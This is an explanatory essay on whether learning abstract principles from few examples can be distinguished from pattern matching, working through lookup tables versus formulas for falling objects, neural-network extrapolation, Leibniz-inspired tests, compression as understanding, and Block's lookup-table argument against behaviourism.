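# Can learning abstract principles from few examples be told apart from sophisticated pattern matching?

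## What is the difference supposed to be?

Abstraction means extracting a rule or relation from particular cases in a form that applies to cases with different surface features. Pattern matching means answering a new case by its resemblance to stored or frequently seen cases, without using the rule that generates the right answers. People, animals and computer programs do some of each, and the two give the same answers over a long run of ordinary cases. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have argued for decades about how to tell which of the two produced a correct answer. They often ask whether the learner understands the principle or only produces answers that fit it. They also disagree about what understanding is, and some doubt that the word marks a real distinction.

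*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary programs that illustrate the contrast. Each takes a number of seconds and returns the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of observed falls and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. On one assessment, LOOK-UP returns the correct distance for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%. EQUATION can do worse because its formula ignores air resistance, which affected the falls recorded in the table.

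Two scientists, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, accept both figures but disagree about which system understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark considers test performance at least part of understanding, and so picks LOOK-UP. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because the formula captures something about the process that produces the distances, and treats the scores as indirect evidence at best.

### The example in numbers

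Without air resistance, and with g at 9.8 metres per second squared, an object falls 19.6 m in 2 seconds and 44.1 m in 3 seconds. If the table holds these two values and none between them, it has no answer for 2.5 seconds. With one small addition, straight-line interpolation between the two nearest entries, it gives 31.85 m, which is 4% more than the true distance of 30.6 m. An examiner who tolerated errors of 5% would mark both the table and the formula right.

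The line between the two entries rises 24.5 m per second, so extending it to 10 seconds gives a fall of 215.6 m. The object actually falls 490 m.

The small error and the large one have the same source. A straight line through the entries for times a and b departs from the true curve by ½g(t − a)(t − b), which is about 1.2 m at 2.5 seconds and about 274 m at 10 seconds. Adding entries greatly reduces the small error but hardly changes the large one. With an entry for every tenth of a second, the worst error between neighbouring entries shrinks to about a centimetre, and no ordinary test inside the range would tell the table from the formula. Yet the line through the last two entries, at 2.9 and 3 seconds, still gives only about 246 m at 10 seconds.

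The table does not work if gravity changes. On the Moon g is about 1.6, so an object falls 5 m in 2.5 seconds. The table still gives 31.85 m because gravity is not one of its inputs, and more measurements on Earth would not fix this. Someone could multiply every entry by 1.6/9.8 to get a correct table for the Moon, but they would be relying on the fact that distance is proportional to g, which is not in the table.

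The same goes for a formula with the Earth's value built in, such as d = 4.9t², which is right at 10 seconds on Earth but on the Moon is as wrong as the table. So a system can have more or less of a rule, depending on which quantities can change without making its answers wrong. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, makes a similar point with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe had accurate positions for the planets and could predict new ones by interpolating. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from an inverse-square law of force. Freeborn credits Brahe with some understanding, Kepler with more and Newton with the most.

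### Systems that learn from examples

The AI systems at the centre of the current debate are neural networks, and nobody writes a table or a formula into them. A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear step. A training program sets the weights by feeding in an example, comparing the network's output with the right answer, shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this for a very large number of examples. Whatever the network has learned is then in its weights, and nobody can simply read off whether they amount to a table, a formula or something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes modern deep learning, which uses networks of many layers, as the learning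 of "complex relationships and abstract features" from very large datasets. Whether those features are abstract in the sense at issue here still has to be shown.

Many networks resemble the table with its straight lines in one respect. As Freeborn explains, the most common kind of unit outputs zero for negative sums and passes positive ones through unchanged, and a network built from such units computes a function made of flat pieces joined at their edges. With time as the only input, the function is a series of connected straight segments. Training determines where the segments meet, but after the last joint the line continues straight and diverges from the curve of a real fall.

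Networks with S-shaped units fail differently. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that the output of such a network approaches a constant as the input moves away from the training range. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, illustrate the consequence with a simulated cannon. They train a standard network on shots with launch speeds from 30 to 60. When they use it to predict the path of a shot at 65, the predicted shot falls short of the target.

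A network may still be able to hold a rule. In *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) built small learned simulators of physical systems, including a shallow layer of water. They supplied the general form of the equations, including how gravity enters, and left the particular functions to be learned in training. The simulators predicted correctly for strengths of gravity outside the training data, while networks of equal size without the supplied form did no better than chance. Wang and colleagues explain that many functions agree inside the training range but differ outside it, so more data from inside the range cannot pick out the right one. The learner also needs a prior, which is whatever it brings to the examples that makes some rules more likely than others.

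Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are first trained to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. After training, they can also pick up a new task from a few examples in their input, with no change to their weights. For example, a user might enter three fall times with the distances fallen, then a fourth time with the distance left blank. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Nested Learning* (2025) traces the term to Brown and colleagues, who in 2020 defined it as a model's use of knowledge from its earlier training to infer and perform a new task from the context alone. This definition matters for any claim about learning from few examples because the model has already seen much more than the three examples in the prompt, very likely including physics textbooks.

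### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

The usual way to check a trained system is a held-out test, in which the examiner sets aside some of the available cases before training and tests the system on them afterwards. Generalisation is correct performance on cases the system was not trained on, and a system that had stored only its training examples would fail. But held-out cases come from the same source as the training cases. If the training data cover falls of up to 3 seconds, a held-out test might include a fall of 2.5 seconds, and the table with straight lines would pass.

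An out-of-distribution test uses cases of a kind that the training examples did not include. The questions about 10 seconds and the Moon are both such tests. The Moon question is more demanding because it changes something that never varied in training.

With one input, it is easy to see what lies outside the range. It is harder with the hundreds or thousands of inputs that real systems take. Freeborn reports that Balestriero and colleagues found that in spaces of more than about a hundred dimensions, almost every new case falls outside the region that the training cases enclose. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions. By that standard, nearly everything a network does is extrapolation, including its routine successes. A network can also fail on cases inside the range. In an experiment that Freeborn recounts, Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever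 number it received, using only even numbers. It handled nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones, although every odd number lies between two even ones.

Calling a case out-of-distribution therefore requires judging which differences between cases matter. Chen and colleagues raise this as an open problem for assessing understanding by behaviour alone, since the examiner has to decide beforehand which features are relevant and what should stay the same when those features change.

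A test can also check a relation between quantities rather than their particular values. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) did this for falling objects in AI-generated videos in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*. Single balls fell with an effective gravity of between 0.38 and 2.27 metres per second squared, depending on the model, which is closer to the Moon's gravity than to the Earth's. This might only mean that the videos had the wrong scale or ran too slowly, so the researchers also tested scenes in which two balls fell from different heights. By the formula, the ratio of the squares of the falling times must equal the ratio of the heights, whatever the strength of gravity or the units. Most of the models broke this rule too.

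The researchers then gave one of the models extra training on 100 clips of a single falling ball. Its effective gravity rose from 1.81 to 6.43, and the improvement carried over to two-ball drops and inclined planes, neither of which appeared in the clips. If the model had only learned to match new scenes to the 100 clips, it would not obviously have improved on inclined planes. But 6.43 is still about two-thirds of the true value, so the model had not yet learned the law.

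### From lookup to general rule

The table and the formula are the two ends of a scale, and real learners mostly seem to sit somewhere between them.

A strict lookup table is at the bottom. It stores an answer for each possible input and computes nothing else. LOOK-UP is an incomplete lookup table. Freeborn treats pure memorising as the limiting case with no understanding, because the table grows with every case added while the formula stays one line long.

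The next step up is answering by similarity to stored cases, as the table does once it can draw lines between its entries. The natural test for this is to delete cases. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) calls a system's reasoning case-based if removing similar cases from its training data damages its answers, and rule-based if the removal makes no difference. If a table has entries for 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds and the middle two are deleted, the line used for 2.5 seconds runs between 4.9 m and 78.4 m, and the answer changes from 31.85 m to 41.65 m. The formula still gives 30.6 m. In the paper's tests of this kind, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, depended on similar cases when solving mathematical problems. That finding is about the models of 2024, but the method can still be used on later ones.

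The next possibility is a collection of heuristics, rules of thumb that each hold over a limited range. For falling objects, they might include "a fall of two to three seconds covers 20 to 45 metres" and "past five seconds, never answer less than 120". No single rule gives the distance, but enough of them together can determine it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes language models as doing arithmetic this way. It classifies individual units in a network by the heuristic each one serves, such as favouring results within a certain range or with a certain pattern of digits. Heuristics differ from mere resemblance because they compute something and apply to cases that nobody stored. But no general rule connects them, so the collection has no way to handle cases that the separate heuristics don't cover.

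At the top is the general rule, a single procedure that covers all the cases, with the quantities that matter free to vary.

There are no sharp boundaries between the steps. A fine enough table is as good as the rule within the table's range, and a large enough set of heuristics may be as good over a wider range. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a single language model can contain the whole range of mechanisms at once, from memorised fragments of text to compact general procedures. On their view, we should ask which mechanism produces the answers to a given task in a given model, rather than where language models in general belong on the scale. This seems right, but it makes testing harder, because evidence that a model used a rule on one problem is only weak evidence that it will use one on the next.

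### What constitutes understanding, and what is only evidence of it

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode agree on the facts about the two programs. Chen and colleagues trace their disagreement to a distinction that discussions of AI often skip, between what constitutes understanding and what is only evidence of it. People usually take a law student's high score on the bar exam as a sign of legal understanding because, in people, a high score tends to go with relevant knowledge, experience and abilities. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored within the top 10%. If such a score constitutes legal understanding, GPT-4 has it. If the score is only evidence, its strength depends on whether high scores go with the same things in machines as in students, which we cannot assume. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly attributes disputes over whether AI systems understand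 more to different assumptions about what understanding requires than to conflicting observations.

Chen and colleagues set out two core accounts of what understanding requires. On model-based accounts, understanding consists in a system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms. EQUATION has the better claim to understanding on these accounts because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time, and LOOK-UP does not. This would be true even if the two programs gave identical answers on every input anyone tried. But it is hard to say which internal properties count and to find reliable ways of detecting them. A system might also encode knowledge that it fails to use correctly. If a brain scan showed that someone's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but that person regularly misapplied the law, most people would hesitate to say that he or she understood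 it.

On ability-based accounts, understanding is a matter of what a system can do. Dr Benchmark's version favours LOOK-UP, which scores 83%. But an ability extends beyond the questions on one test. EQUATION can answer questions about times missing from the table and LOOK-UP can't, so an ability-based account that includes generalisation favours EQUATION. That verdict depends on new cases, though, and the account would give no grounds for objecting to a table that covered them all.

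Inferring an ability from observed answers is hard in any case. If EQUATION does well on falls in a vacuum, it may understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. A system's performance on a given occasion can also differ from its competence, meaning what it is able to do. A badly framed test can hide competence that would show under other conditions, and tuning a system to a familiar test can raise its score well beyond its real ability.

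One could add further requirements to either account, such as experience. Perhaps understanding, or some kinds of it, involves feeling or being conscious of something, as in understanding another person's grief. We can't readily judge the two programs by this requirement. Chen and colleagues suggest only that it may partly explain the appeal of John Searle's story about a man who answers Chinese messages from a rule book, since a real speaker of Chinese would have experiences that the man lacks. They also note that people's feeling of having understood something is a poor guide to whether they have.

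The other requirement is that the model or the ability came about through the right causal connection with the thing understood. On this view, an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949" has some claim to understand strawberries, partly because the pictures behind that label were of strawberries. The example doesn't specify whether LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements or where EQUATION came from. If the entries are real measurements, LOOK-UP is directly connected to real falls, but only in the settings measured, and it would be generous to credit it with an understanding of gravity. Chen and colleagues think it likely that measurements shaped EQUATION at some point, which might support crediting it with that understanding.

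Whether a system has learned a principle from a few examples depends on its history, because abstraction by definition starts from particular cases. A programmer may have typed the formula into EQUATION. A learner that worked out the same formula from three measured falls would have done something EQUATION never did, even if the two programs returned the same distance for any given time.

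## What tests can be drawn from Leibniz?

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), the German philosopher and mathematician who developed calculus independently of Newton, had four ideas that bear on whether a learner has grasped a principle. No standard test of understanding is named after him, but each idea can be made into a test with some reconstruction. His own subjects were God, animals and the soul, and the tests do not always serve his purposes.

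### Reasons and exceptions

Leibniz argues in the preface to the *New Essays on Human Understanding* (2005 edition), his reply to the English philosopher John Locke, that the senses supply only instances, and that no number of instances proves a rule must hold everywhere. For example, the Greeks and Romans always saw day turn into night and back within 24 hours, but they would have been wrong to think that this happens all over the Earth, since it doesn't happen near the North Pole.

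Leibniz calls someone an "empiric" if they rely on regularities without asking what explains them. Empirics expect what has happened once to happen again in any case that looks similar in the ways they have noticed, without knowing whether the same reasons apply. This is close to what pattern matching means here. Leibniz thinks that animals, so far as anyone can tell, are empirics in everything. People can also look for the reason behind a regularity, and so learn when to allow for exceptions.

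Day length shows how knowing the reason for a pattern can reveal its exceptions. It depends on the latitude φ and the sun's angle north of the equator, δ, which is about 23.4° at midsummer. If H is the angle the Earth turns through between noon and sunset, then cos H = −tan φ tan δ, ignoring the bending of light by the atmosphere. The Earth turns 15° an hour, so the day lasts 2H/15 hours. At midsummer that is 13.9 hours at 30° north and 14.8 hours at 40°. An empiric who drew a straight line through these two figures would expect a day of about 17 and a half hours at 70°, followed by a night. But at 70° the product of the tangents is 1.19, and no angle has a cosine of −1.19, because the sun does not set. The product passes 1 at a latitude of 66.6°, so someone with the formula can work out where the midsummer sun stops setting without having gone there.

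The test is whether a system that has learned a rule from ordinary cases can predict where the rule will fail, and how. A general warning is not enough. Someone could add an alarm to a table of day lengths that sounds whenever a question is far from every entry. It would sound at 70° north, but also at 5° north, where day and night alternate as usual, because it detects unfamiliar cases whether or not they are exceptions.

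One objection is that a system may have stored the exceptions, since the training data of any large language model includes descriptions of the midnight sun. An examiner can avoid this problem by asking about an imaginary planet whose axis tilts by 40°, where the boundary of the midnight sun would be at latitude 50°. A model could still answer correctly, though, if its training data included the formula from a textbook. In that case it would have used a principle without extracting it from a few examples.

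People often fail the test as well, as Leibniz says in the *Monadology* (2004 edition), his 1714 summary of his philosophy. He writes that we are mere empirics in three quarters of what we do, and that only the astronomer has a reason for expecting the sun to rise tomorrow. So a failure shows something about how a learner handles one regularity, but little about what the learner could do with another. Leibniz, however, drew a sharper line between kinds of creature, holding that only rational souls are capable of abstract thought, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* explains.

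The astronomer's reason may also be just a further regularity. The formula for day length assumes that the Earth will keep turning and that its axis will stay tilted, and people know both from observation. Leibniz accepts part of this point, noting that the sun might one day cease to exist, so the cycle of day and night is not an eternal truth even in Greece. He thought that reason reaches necessary truths in subjects such as logic and mathematics. For facts about nature, the test therefore measures how deep a learner's reasons go. The astronomer can use the formula for day length to predict the exception at the pole, but not the end of the sun.

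In the *Monadology*, Leibniz also notes that a dog beaten with a stick whines or runs away when it next sees the stick. He explains that one powerful impression can have the same effect as long habit. If he is right, learning from few examples is not evidence that the learner has found a reason, because an empiric can also learn from a single case.

According to Leibniz, animals are easy to trap because they expect things that look alike to turn out alike. An examiner can set a similar trap with a case that has all the familiar surface features but a different underlying cause. The examiner can also change a feature that should make no difference. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) uses this second kind of check and calls it Leibniz's test. Its small networks learned tasks such as reversing a sequence from examples of up to 40 steps, and some also received the number of each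 step as an input. The researchers then added the same amount, up to 460, to every step number. A network that had learned to reverse sequences should ignore this shift. Networks trained on reversal, duplication and one other task changed at most 0.05% of their answers, and all of them handled sequences of 500 steps without error. The check looks for dependence on an irrelevant feature using only sequences of familiar length, before that dependence has caused any mistakes.

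*On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) applies Leibniz's complaint about empirics to deep learning. It argues that deep learning can produce a prediction without representing why the prediction holds, and so revives an old temptation to mistake regularity for law. This describes how such networks usually work, and the paper does not claim that they are limited to working this way. The simulators built by Wang and colleagues suggest that they are not, since they predicted correctly for new strengths of gravity once they had the general form of the equations.

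### Simplicity

In the sixth section of the *Discourse on Metaphysics* (2004 edition), written in 1686, Leibniz imagines someone scattering dots over a page at random. He says that a single formula can always generate a line that passes through all of them in order, and that the outline of a face has a formula too. So finding a rule that fits the data proves nothing, since there always is one. Leibniz adds that when a rule is very complex, people regard whatever fits it as irregular. He believed that God chose the order that is "at once simplest in general rules and richest in phenomena".

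If no two dots lie one above the other, the formula is easy to construct. Take n dots at positions x₁ to xₙ with heights y₁ to yₙ. For each dot i, let Lᵢ(x) be the product of the fractions (x − xⱼ)/(xᵢ − xⱼ) over all the other dots j. This equals 1 at dot i and 0 at every other dot. The curve

p(x) = y₁L₁(x) + y₂L₂(x) + … + yₙLₙ(x)

therefore passes through them all. It is a polynomial of degree n − 1 at most, and it generally takes n coefficients to write down. Since there were only n heights to begin with, the formula has saved nothing.

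Suppose that four dots at positions 1 to 4 have heights of 3, 1, 4 and 1. The cubic through them has a height of −19 at position 5. If the fifth dot has a height of 5 instead, the cubic was wrong, and a more complicated curve has to replace it. By contrast, an object falling in a vacuum travels 4.9, 19.6, 44.1 and 78.4 m after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. Fitting a cubic to these distances gives 4.9t², because the other coefficients are zero. Every later measurement falls on the same curve, so one coefficient is enough to describe any number of measurements.

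Simplicity matters even more when measurements contain errors. If the distance at 3 seconds is recorded as 44.4 m, which is 30 cm too high, the cubic through the four points gives 425 m at 10 seconds, 65 m short of the true distance of 490 m. Fitting the simpler formula d = at² to the same four points by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors, gives 490.8 m. The simpler formula predicts far better than the cubic, although it fits the data slightly worse.

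#### Chaitin's version

Leibniz did not say how to measure the simplicity of a rule. Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician at IBM, worked out a measure in the 1960s and learned only decades later that Leibniz had anticipated the idea. Chaitin (2002) sums up his view in *On the intelligibility of the universe* as "comprehension is compression". He regards a scientific theory as a computer program that calculates the observations, and a smaller program as a better theory. In *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* he adds that a theory with as many bits as its data is worthless. A theory of that size always exists, because a program can contain the data and print them.

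Chaitin, in *Leibniz, Information, Math and Physics*, defines the complexity of an object X as the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen computer U produce it:

H(X) = the smallest |p| for which U(p) = X

Here p is a program and |p| is its length. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits.

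If a short program reproduces a long record of observations, chance is a poor explanation, because few strings can be compressed by much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than those strings. Each program produces at most one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be compressed by more than ten bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than twenty.

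#### Objections to program size

No program can calculate this measure of complexity for every string. Suppose one could. A programmer could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The search program might be only 10,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program of under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. Chaitin uses an argument of this form to prove that no general procedure can decide which programs eventually stop.

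The practical effect is limited. Anyone who finds a short program has shown that the data are at least that compressible, and comparing two known theories only requires their lengths. But there is no general way to prove that data have no short program. Dots at heights 3, 1, 4, 1 and 5 look random, and polynomials don't help compress them, but the heights are the first digits of π, and a short program can compute as many more as needed. The simplicity test can therefore confirm that a rule exists, but failing to find a short program is much weaker evidence that there is no rule.

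A more serious difficulty is that program length depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-letter command for printing LOOK-UP's entire table, the table is simpler than the formula. Chaitin usually answers this kind of worry by pointing out that a universal computer U can imitate any computer C if it is first given a fixed set of instructions, called a prefix. Switching from C to U therefore adds at most the length of the prefix. That length does not depend on the data, so it hardly matters when there is enough data.

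When a learner has only a handful of examples, the choice of programming language can decide which rule counts as the simplest. Three measured falls take up perhaps a few dozen bits, while a prefix that describes a whole programming language can easily take up thousands. The language is in effect a prior, because it makes some rules short and others long before the learner has seen any examples.

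Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) provides a practical case, a small neural network called CompressARC that solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. CompressARC has no earlier training. It starts each puzzle from random weights and looks for the shortest description of that puzzle it can find, sometimes from only two example pairs. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, it solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles with only 76,000 adjustable numbers. This is good evidence that compression can produce generalisation from very few examples. But Liao and Gu describe the network's architecture as heavily engineered, and the architecture serves as the language in which the descriptions are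 short, so some of what CompressARC uses to solve a puzzle came from its designers.

#### Is compression understanding?

Wilkenfeld argues in *Understanding as Compression* that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. This definition requires more than compressed storage, since a program can shrink a photograph by exploiting repeated colours and nobody would credit it with knowing what the photograph shows.

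Wilkenfeld's main example is a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, even a trivial one, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the rules of the system and the general plan of the proof, and reconstructs the rest. On the day of the exam the student may well be able to recite more than the logician, but the logician can work out much more from what he or she remembers.

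Wilkenfeld agrees that not every kind of compression improves understanding. Someone might notice a run of similar symbols in a proof, remember a quick rule for that run and memorize the rest. He replies that his definition is about people, who would hardly ever find such a trick useful for reconstructing a proof. This reply may work for people, but it does not help with machines, since Wilkenfeld himself says that a pattern of symbols is a fine way for a computer to store a proof.

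His argument that understanding has to be generative, so that a person can apply what they already have to new cases, does carry over. The formula for falling objects gives distances that nobody has measured, whereas a compressed file returns only what went into it. A better criterion for machines would therefore require a compact rule that also gives correct answers beyond the cases that produced it. *Compressing Graphs* proposes that the content of understanding must also have the structure of a network of connected items, as well as being compressible.

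How compact a rule is also depends on which data it has to cover. Wilkenfeld discusses 22 data points scattered around a quadratic curve. A tenth-degree polynomial fits them more closely. He accepts that, for someone who wanted to understand only those 22 points, the tenth-degree polynomial would give more understanding than the quadratic with a list of its errors. The quadratic is better for understanding the wider world, because it predicts new points more accurately. He leaves open an older worry, associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein, that someone who seems to use the quadratic may be using a function that matches it up to some enormous number and then diverges.

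Compression is easier to judge in a theory than in a learner. If all LOOK-UP's entries came from falls in a vacuum, a one-line program would reproduce them, so the data would be highly compressible. But LOOK-UP stores the entries one by one, and it would give the same answers if it calculated them with that program. To find out how compactly a system holds what it has learned, an examiner must either look inside the system or find indirect evidence.

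### Inside the mill

In a famous argument in section 17 of the *Monadology*, Leibniz imagines a machine that can think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a visitor can walk around in it as in a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and "never anything to account for a perception". He concludes that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines. Pomona College's *Room Arguments* (2025), a course handout, prints the passage next to Searle's story of the man with the rule book, which has a similar structure.

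Leibniz applied his argument to brains as well as mills. Lodge, in *Leibniz’s Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, quotes a draft letter of 1702 in which Leibniz says that no machinery or motions in the brain would reveal the source of perception. The obvious objection, that a visitor to an enlarged brain would find nothing better than a visitor to the mill, therefore does not show that he contradicts himself. But it does create a problem for anyone who wants to use the mill against computers while believing that human brains perceive, because if the argument rules out perception in computers, it also rules it out in brains.

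A stronger objection is that a whole can have properties that its parts lack. A calculating machine can add, for example, though none of its wheels can. Strickland, in *The Monadology*, points out that Leibniz's claim is more careful than it first seems. Leibniz says that the visitor finds nothing among the cogs that would *explain* a perception, rather than that the visitor fails to see one there. An answer to him must therefore show how the arrangement of the parts produces the property, as an engineer can for addition, and not just assert that wholes have properties of their own.

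Scholars dispute why Leibniz thought this impossible for perception. On one reading, he relies only on the reader's inability to imagine an explanation, which is weak evidence. Lodge notes that Leibniz warned in 1702 that failing to conceive of something does not prove it impossible. Lodge prefers a reading based on Leibniz's definition of perception as the representation of many things in a single unified thing. A machine consists of parts, which themselves consist of parts, so it never has the required unity. Lodge also finds, in other texts, an argument that perceiving is an activity and that mere matter is passive. A reader who rejects these views of perception and matter has little reason to accept the conclusion.

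None of these readings concerns the difference between learning a rule and matching resemblances. Leibniz's dog perceives the stick, remembers the beating and expects another, all without reasoning. If machinery can't perceive, it can be neither an empiric like the dog nor an astronomer who reasons. The argument can't be used to tell the two kinds of learner apart because it rules out both.

The visit to the mill is more useful as a test of rule-following, where it supports the opposite conclusion. Leibniz built one of the first calculating machines, which multiplied by repeated addition. To multiply 365 by 24, the operator turned a crank four times, shifted part of the mechanism by one decimal place and turned the crank twice more. A patient visitor inside an enlarged version would see only metal pushing metal, but could work out that each turn adds 365, that a wheel passing 9 moves its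 neighbour on by one, and that the machine contains no list of products. Another mill might contain a card for every multiplication and an arm that fetches the right one. The two machines could give the same answers, but a visitor could still tell them apart from the inside. Researchers are trying to inspect neural networks in the same way, though without a builder's plan of the machinery.

### Same answers, different processes

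Leibniz's law is the principle that if x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. It follows that if anything is true of one but not the other, they are different things. A single difference is therefore enough to show that two systems use different processes, no matter how often their answers agree.

Two systems that give the same answers on a test can still differ in what they would do under other conditions. Removing nearby entries would change the answers from the table of falls but not those from the formula, and the processes differ in this way even if nobody ever removes an entry. The time each system takes, the memory it uses and the pattern of its errors can also reveal differences.

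Agreement is much weaker evidence. Leibniz did hold a principle that runs in the opposite direction, the identity of indiscernibles, according to which two things can never be exactly alike in all their qualities. But this requires agreement in every quality, and a test compares only some of the outputs. Even the outputs can part company later. The formula

d = 4.9t² + c(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)

agrees with 4.9t² at 1, 2 and 3 seconds whatever the value of c, because the added term is zero at all three times. With c equal to 1, it gives 994 m at 10 seconds instead of 490. The same trick works for any finite number of test questions.

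Complete agreement in outputs would not settle the matter either. In successive seconds, a dropped object falls 4.9 m multiplied by 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Two programs could always agree on the total distance after a whole number of seconds, even if one added up the odd numbers and the other squared the time.

This example also shows that a difference between two programs proves little by itself. The two programs use different processes, but both follow a general rule. On Leibniz's view no two things are perfectly alike, so even two copies of EQUATION running on different computers must differ somehow, but that difference has no bearing on what they understand. The examiner first has to say which differences separate abstraction from pattern matching. Sensitivity to the removal of similar cases is a good candidate.

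Another mistake is to count what people believe about a process as one of its properties. An examiner may know that program A uses a formula without knowing whether program B does, but A and B could still be the same program under two names. For the same reason, an examiner's surprise at how a system works cannot show that it works differently from a person.

If matching answers on a short test prove little, one response is to make the test much broader. René Descartes proposed this in the fifth part of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), before Leibniz was born. He gave two signs for telling a machine in human shape from a real person. First, the machine might utter words, even suitable ones when someone touched it in a particular place, but it could not arrange words to answer sensibly whatever people said to it. Second, it might do some things as well as people or better, but it would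 fail at others, which would show that it was not acting from understanding. Descartes called reason a universal instrument, useful in all kinds of situations, whereas he thought a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action.

Descartes looks for competence across many activities, unlike the test of exceptions, which examines one activity in depth. A clock, for example, measures time more accurately than any person can, but nobody takes this as a sign of intelligence, because it can do nothing else. But Descartes infers too much from failure. Someone who can't cook may still understand why objects fall, and a system that fails at one task may likewise have a general rule for another.

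Success is also hard to interpret. Language models now give sensible answers to most of what people say to them, so the first of Descartes's signs no longer distinguishes machines from people. Descartes thought that in practice no machine could have enough special arrangements to act in all the situations of life as reason makes people act, though he did not claim to have proved that such a machine was inconceivable. He was estimating how much a machine could hold at a time when the most complex machines were clocks and moving statues.

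## Could a lookup table pass every test of behaviour?

Descartes doubted that a machine could have enough special arrangements to cope with everything people might say to it. If one could, a lookup table, which only retrieves stored answers, might hold a sensible conversation without using any principle. Philosophers have used this possibility to argue that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is intelligent. Their critics reply that the table would have to be impossibly large.

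### Turing's test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test he called the imitation game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if judges do no better than chance over repeated trials. Turing predicted that by the end of the century an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

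Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, explains that Turing considered passing the test sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might fail only because it did not sound like a person. Repeated trials matter because a machine typing at random could, with extraordinary luck, produce one good conversation.

The judge sees only the messages. If passing the test is sufficient, it makes no difference whether the machine worked out its replies from general principles or looked them up in a table.

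### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how it is produced. He first improves the test, because human judges are easy to fool. ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, worked mainly by spotting keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It had no intelligence, yet its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

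Block therefore drops the judge and considers defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He speaks of a capacity because people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid can be intelligent without showing it. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensible" without referring to intelligence. This gives him a strong version of behaviourism to attack. Behaviourism is the view that having a mind is a matter of what a system does or would do.

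His argument then runs as follows:

1. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of different conversations that fit into an hour is finite.
2. In some of these conversations, everything that one of the parties types is sensible. A very large team with enough time could find and record them all.
3. A simple machine could use the recordings to converse. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three, and so on.
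4. The machine can reply sensibly to anything the interrogator types, so it meets the definition.
5. But it only retrieves what other people wrote, and has "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The capacity for sensible replies is therefore not sufficient for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

Block calls this conclusion psychologism. The team could keep the replies consistent by modelling them on a particular person, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha. They could also save space by arranging the conversations as a tree, with a branch for each thing the interrogator might type and a single reply to each.

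Most of the dispute is about step 5. Block defends it with the story of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so they are playing each other. Similarly, if Block's machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would be different, because its intelligence would be its own even though people had built it.

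Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to borrow intelligence from, so his argument does not depend on the borrowing. He thinks the machine lacks a certain richness of information processing. He suggests that this richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, but admits that he cannot say much more. His example therefore settles the case of a pure lookup table, but leaves open how far a system must move from lookup towards general rules to count as intelligent.

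Block denies that a lookup table would be intelligent, but he does not require every intelligent being to work like a person. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but process information very differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

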